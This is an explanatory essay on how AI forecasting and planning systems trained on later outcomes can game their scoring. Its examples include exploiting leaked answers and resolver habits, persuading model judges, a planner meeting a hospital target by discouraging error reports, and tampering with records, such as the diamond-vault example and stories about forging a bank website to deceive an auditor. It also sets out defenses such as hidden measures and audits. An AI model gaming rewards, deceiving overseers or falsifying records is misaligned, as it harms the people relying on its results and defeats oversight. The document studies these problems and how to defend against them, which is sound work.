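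A model can infer the answers to other questions from the fact that they have already been graded. Suppose that in 2025 a researcher tests a model on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could know the answer in 2025 only if it was no. *Pitfalls* found that at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another could be answered by similar reasoning.

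A forecaster can also learn how often questions in the set resolve yes. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts of 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. Poor calibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, accounted for 0.018 of GPT-5's score of 0.149. Correcting it would have moved GPT-5 to about 0.131, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 0.134, without making it any better at distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones. Good calibration is a skill, but a correction learned from one set of questions may not suit another.

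Gambling can also help a forecaster get the top score when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a repeatedly flipped coin that is equally likely to be biased toward heads or tails. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who always bets on heads loses 0.64 per flip if the coin favors heads and 0.87 if it favors tails. An honest forecaster says 50% and loses 0.69 either way. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. A developer who trains twenty models and keeps the top scorer may therefore keep a lucky gambler. Retesting the models on a separate period with different major events would expose most lucky gamblers.

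The last way is to learn the resolver's habits, because a forecaster gets the best score by stating the chance that the resolver will rule yes. If the resolver often misses additions to a sanctions list, the forecaster scores better by understating how likely they are. Although the forecaster isn't wrong about the facts, anyone who reads its forecast as the chance of new sanctions will underestimate that chance.

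Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues argue that a resolver's errors add only noise as long as the resolver never sees the forecasts. This is true of random errors, but if the resolver answers "no" whenever its search finds nothing, training will reward the forecaster for predicting those answers. Their results suggest that this wasn't the main source of improvement. The model's score improved by 0.068 on the Metaculus questions but by only 0.045 on the questions Gemini had resolved, where learning Gemini's tendencies would have helped.

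Models can learn an evaluator's habits in other settings. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers trained models on programming tasks with a flawed evaluator. The models visibly cheated only once they could also measurably predict what the evaluator would accept. No one seems to have tested a trained forecaster for this. A researcher could check several hundred rulings by hand, pick out the wrong ones, and see whether training had moved the model's forecasts toward them.

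### When the system helps choose the question

A forecaster that can choose its questions can improve its average Brier score, where lower is better, by picking easy ones. If it reports the true probabilities, it will average 0.25 on coin tosses and about 0.02 on events with a 2% chance.

Chandak and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Their model had to give an answer, such as a name, and its confidence q in that answer. One version of the reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model's best guess has a chance c of being right and it honestly reports q = c, its expected reward is

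c[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − c)c² = c²

A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns only 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every correct answer raised the guess's average score to 0.11, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

A system that drafts its own criteria could go further and write questions that resolve in its favor by default, or include an ambiguity that it can use to dispute a loss. People have done both on prediction markets. Whether training would produce the same behavior in an AI system is conjecture, since no published experiment seems to have given an AI system the opportunity. *Pitfalls* proposes measuring how much a forecaster improves on the human crowd's forecast for the same question. This would remove most of the benefit of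 picking easy questions, because the crowd does well on them too.

### When the system argues its case

Many plans and reports won't have a clear outcome for months or years, so developers often have another model score them immediately. Some of the clearest evidence of gaming comes from training on such scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes research in which one model repeatedly revised its work to get higher scores from another, and the scores kept rising while the true quality fell.

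*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes experiments in which a judge's approval was the only reward. A separate checker monitored the training without affecting it. The researchers predicted which tricks a model would adopt by multiplying the number of responses it writes per training step, how often it already uses each trick, and how often that trick fools the judge. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears once in 1,000 responses and fools the judge half the time earns a reward about once every eight steps.

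The untrained model rarely used these tricks. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 kinds that the researchers tracked. But on a hard problem, a trick may produce the only rewarded response in the group, and training then reinforces it strongly. In four runs the researchers blocked one trick, and in three of them they correctly predicted which trick would take over. The judge's error rates alone didn't predict the replacement in any of the four runs.

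A resolver ruling on a past event has an advantage over these judges because it can look up what happened. But if it also reads the system's account of events, training could reward the system for being persuasive. This is an inference from the experiments with judges, and nobody seems to have tested it on later outcomes.

### When the system can act on the world

A planner that can affect the outcome has the most ways to satisfy the criteria. Suppose a hospital group asks an AI system for a plan to reduce medication errors, and rewards the system if "reported incidents fall 30% within a year". Staff currently make 1,000 errors a year and report 60% of them, so the plan meets the criterion if reports fall from 600 to 420.

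| Plan | Errors | Share reported | Reports | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a barcode before each dose | 700 | 60% | 420 | Success |
| Lengthen the report form and require a manager's signature | 1,000 | 42% | 420 | Success |
| Use the longer form and employ fewer pharmacists | 1,100 | 38% | 418 | Success |
| Scan barcodes and protect staff who report errors | 700 | 90% | 630 | Failure |

All four rulings apply the criteria correctly, yet the third plan succeeds despite harming patients, and the fourth fails even though it is probably the best for them. The system could choose the longer form without lying or intending any harm. It only has to look for the plan most likely to meet the target, because a new form is cheaper and more certain to work than new equipment. It can even defend the form by arguing that detailed reports are more useful.

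The hospital group could do better by having outside reviewers examine a random sample of patient records from before and after the plan. If errors affected 5% of patients at first and 3.5% afterward, the reviewers would need about 2,800 records from each year for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The group could also track how often staff give drugs that reverse overdoses, which they already record for other reasons. A rise in the share of reports that describe serious harm would be another warning that staff are reporting fewer errors, since those put off by a long form will probably stop reporting minor errors first.

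The evidence that trained models exploit the way they are scored comes mostly from computer tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the same tasks, which they could complete properly or by exploiting the scoring. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey treats the comparison as suggestive because it covers only one family of models under one test procedure.

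It is still conjecture that a model trained on forecasts or plans would interfere with events outside the computer to earn its reward. Training on past questions can't reward interference, because the outcome is fixed before the model answers. Han and colleagues' live training could in principle reward it, but their small models could only search the Web and state a probability.

### When the record is false

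The hospital's reviewers can find unreported errors because the patient records still show them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens if a system can falsify everything people might check. In its main example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Engineers train a model to predict what the cameras will show, then search for plans that lead to video in which the diamond looks safe. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and make the cameras show a diamond anyway.

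The model presumably represents the difference somewhere, because it has to account for the tampering to predict the video. The engineers could try training it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" on cases they have checked. But in those cases, the truth matches what a person would conclude from the video. A model could therefore get every answer right either by using its representation of the diamond or by predicting the person's conclusion. These methods give different answers only when tampering has made the video misleading, so the engineers can't tell from the training data which one the model has learned.

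Waiting a year helps only if new evidence comes out, for example because the thief tries to sell the diamond. If the system has falsified all the records, a later resolver will read the same false records.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets based on this problem. One contains short programs that simulate the vault. Three checks report the shine and hardness of its contents and whether its description includes a diamond. Some programs remove the diamond and rig all three checks. Another dataset contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI system with a profit target. In one story the target is $5 billion in two months, and the system plans to forge a bank's website and send the auditor a deceptive email.

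A detector has to separate real successes from fake ones without being told which is which. It gets some simple examples whose measurements are known to be free of tampering, and many harder ones whose measurements may have been tampered with. The methods the researchers tried beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but left plenty of room for improvement. The researchers created the tampering themselves, so their work tests whether people could detect it but doesn't show how often a trained system would attempt it.

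Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines another approach, which is to examine how the model arrives at its prediction. If the model predicts that a camera will show a diamond, but for a different internal reason than usual, people should investigate. This might catch tampering that leaves no trace in the record, but the reason can also be unusual when there was no tampering.

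### Why later outcomes are still harder to game

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues point out that a model judge usually evaluates an answer with the same information the forecaster had, so it can share the forecaster's mistakes. A resolver has facts that didn't exist when the forecaster answered. The blog post *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* argues that forecasting is also safer to train for, because rewarding answers that users like encourages flattery, while "what will happen" is a simple and objective target. The post's author would cut the forecaster off from the outside world except for its final answer.

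This argument is convincing for a system that only states probabilities, because good writing can sway a judge but can't change last month's inflation figure. Most of the gaming found in forecasters so far comes from flawed question sets, and testing the forecasters on new questions should reveal it.

The case is weaker once people act on the answers. A widely read forecast that a bank will fail could cause a run on it, even if the forecaster has no other contact with the world. The post also suggests rewarding advice based on whether the user is happy with it later. But advice can change what makes the user happy, so the system would be influencing the outcome that determines its reward.

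Some later signals are also better than others. The author first trained models on Polymarket prices. The models improved quickly on heavily traded questions, but the gains carried over poorly to other questions. The author guesses that the models had learned to find other people's forecasts online. Han and colleagues also let their models read prediction markets and leave open how much this helped.

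### Defenses

Researchers have used most of the obvious defenses, but they have rarely measured how much each one helps.

| Defense | What it makes harder | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria before anyone knows the answer | Wording that gives away or favors an answer | Indirect: removing leaked answers made training useful for Chandak and colleagues |
| Have different people or models write and resolve the questions | Excusing one's own failures | In use, with no published comparison |
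| Hide the system's arguments from the resolver | Winning by persuasion | Turtel and colleagues (2026) did this but didn't test the alternative |
| Keep some measures hidden | Meeting the target and missing its purpose | Tested as a way to detect gaming in mathematics and programming |
| Audit a random sample | Relying on errors in the rulings | Used to estimate error rates, apparently untested as a deterrent |
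| Drop unclear cases | Rewarding arbitrary rulings | Common, but rarely tested separately from other filters |

Hidden measures have the most direct support. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes models trained on mathematics problems that came with a leaked answer. The models learned to copy the answer, which researchers showed by removing it or replacing it with a wrong one. The hospital group could run a similar check by keeping its review of patient records hidden from the planner. A hidden measure loses its value if developers keep retraining the system until it passes, because they are then training the system to satisfy that measure too.

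For audits to deter gaming, the penalty has to make up for the cases that nobody checks. Suppose a successful plan earns 1 point, a gamed plan always succeeds, and an honest plan succeeds with probability h. Auditors check a fraction a of the successes, and a plan they catch gaming loses its point and a further F points. Gaming stops paying when

F > (1 − a − h) / a

If an honest plan has a 50% chance of passing, deterring gaming with a 7% audit rate takes a further penalty of more than 6 points. Bosse and colleagues had about that share of rulings checked. With a 30% audit rate, the further penalty need only be two-thirds of a point. Both figures assume that auditors recognize gaming. If they catch only clumsy gaming, the penalties could train the system to hide it better.

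Dropping unclear cases works well for forecasters, because they can't make an outcome unclear. A planner might be able to obscure an outcome, for instance by recommending that a hospital delete old records. For planners, it seems safer to count a missing record as a failure, at least when the plan caused it to be missing. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used a similar rule during training. They gave unreadable forecasts the worst score so that the model couldn't avoid a bad score by writing nonsense.

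Developers could also study the resolver's weaknesses before training begins, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did for judges. They could run the resolver on a few hundred questions with known answers, sort its errors by type, and check how often the untrained system already does something that each type of error would reward. This wouldn't catch tricks that nobody had thought of, but it would take little work compared with training and would let developers fix the resolver before its errors affect the system.
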